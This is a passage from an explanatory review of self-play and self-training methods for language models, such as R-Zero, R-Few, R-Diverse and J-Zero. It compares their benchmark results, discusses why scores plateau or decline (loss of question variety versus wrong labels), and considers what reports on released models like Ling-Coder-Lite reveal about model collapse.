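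R-Zero replaces old data with new output and selects questions by reward. Either practice can reduce variety, and the measurements do not separate their effects.

### Ways to delay the decline

R-Diverse adds a memory of earlier questions and penalizes the Challenger for writing similar ones. A separate model turns each question into a short program, and the system compares the programs' embeddings so that it can match questions by the reasoning they require. Old questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training data. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average was 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. The average on three tests of general reasoning did not improve between those rounds, at 31.5 after three and 31.4 after five.

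Yu and colleagues use human data to keep the questions varied. Their system, R-Few, gives the Challenger up to five human examples at a time and mixes human questions into the Solver's training. The human data is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers. Over 100 Solver steps, or about ten rounds, R-Few plateaued later than R-Zero, and the length and variety of its questions stayed stable.

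J-Zero replaces the majority vote with a reward model, the Judge, so it also works for tasks without a single right answer. The Judge starts as an off-the-shelf model but trains in every round on pairs of answers whose ranking is assumed in advance. The Solver's answer is ranked above the Challenger's in some pairs, and in others an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is ranked above one written in a single attempt.

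Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round, Claude preferred the Solver's answer in 87.9% of the first kind of pair, but preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of the second kind. The labels for the second kind were therefore usually wrong at first. They were right more than half the time from the fourth round on, and 70% to 80% of the time later.

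J-Zero's scores rose for all ten rounds. The average went from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. Two-thirds of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval. With a frozen Judge, scores stayed close to the full run's for three rounds and then levelled off, ending at 52.7 and 16.4. That is 82% of the full run's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. "Zero data" in J-Zero's title refers to the questions and new preference pairs, since the off-the-shelf Judge already contains knowledge of human preferences.

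Two other systems had not peaked by the end of their reported runs. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to a model that handles images, reports a rise from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with some labelled data and lets the model label the rest. The accuracy of these labels rose over three rounds, unlike that of R-Zero's labels. The main difference may be that this model labelled an existing pool of questions, while R-Zero's Challenger kept generating harder ones.

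Round counts are only roughly comparable. Three rounds of R-Zero take 45 Solver steps at a batch size of 128, while ten rounds of R-Few take 100 steps at a batch size of 512.

### Do external checks help?

Yu and colleagues compared R-Zero with methods that get some or all of their right answers from outside the model. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

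| Method | Source of the right answers | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | The model's majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Running Python code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Source documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | Majority vote and 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | Majority vote and 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

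Absolute Zero checks answers most reliably, by running code, but has the smallest gains. It trains on coding tasks, while the tests measure mathematics and general reasoning. This fits the decomposition of divergence into query shift and response error, since running code corrects answers to the training questions but does not make those questions more like the test. SPICE, which uses documents, and R-Few, which uses human examples, did better than R-Zero, but both sources provide new topics as well as right answers, so the comparison does not show which helped. Yu and colleagues took the results for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper, so training conditions may differ.

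An external source can bring new information into the training loop even when no person writes the questions or answers. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions for a search agent and another learns to answer them, and both rely on an external search environment.

The frozen Judge in J-Zero matches theory more closely. Yi and colleagues' theorem on imperfect verifiers suggests that scores should plateau once the Solver has learned what the Judge can teach, and Chu and colleagues interpret J-Zero's plateau similarly. If the Judge is biased, scores could also fall afterwards, but Chu and colleagues would have seen little of this because they stopped each run once its average benchmark score began to drop. This stopping rule also uses the benchmarks as an external check, which may slightly inflate the final scores.

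Human data can improve the results of self-training even when they do not prevent a decline. In Huang and colleagues' results, the average score over ten benchmarks was 45.0 for training on human-labelled problems, 44.3 for R-Zero and 45.7 for a mixture of the two. Training first with R-Zero and then on the human data did better still, scoring 2.35 points higher in mathematics than training on human data alone. The self-generated questions contain no outside information about the right answers, so their contribution is consistent with the idea that self-training makes a model's existing knowledge easier to use.

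A cleaner test would keep R-Zero's questions and training settings but take the labels from a much stronger model. If scores then kept rising past the third round, wrong labels would be the likely cause of the original decline. If they still fell, loss of variety would be a better explanation.

### Reports on released models

Developers also use synthetic data on a far larger scale than these experiments. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), the report on the code model Ling-Coder-Lite, describes more than 10 million synthetic examples for post-training, generated with methods similar to Evol-Instruct and OSS-Instruct. The developers also used Magpie to draw coding instructions from a teacher model. The training was therefore not a closed loop in which each model learns only from its predecessor, so the project provides little evidence about model collapse.

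The report recommends a high sampling temperature when generating instructions, to make them more varied. This helps with rare topics but changes the proportions of all topics. Suppose a generator has learned that 60% of requests concern writing, 30% coding and 10% medicine, and that one token determines the topic. At a temperature of 1.5, the shares become 52%, 33% and 16%. The query shift is only 0.02, which is probably acceptable in exchange for more medical examples, but the generator no longer reproduces the distribution it learned.

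Reports on released models show that a recipe can produce a useful model, but they do not test a limit. To test one, developers would have to train for many more rounds, or vary the share of real data while keeping everything else the same. They also have good reason to stop while a model is still improving and release the best version, so the released model would not reveal a later decline.
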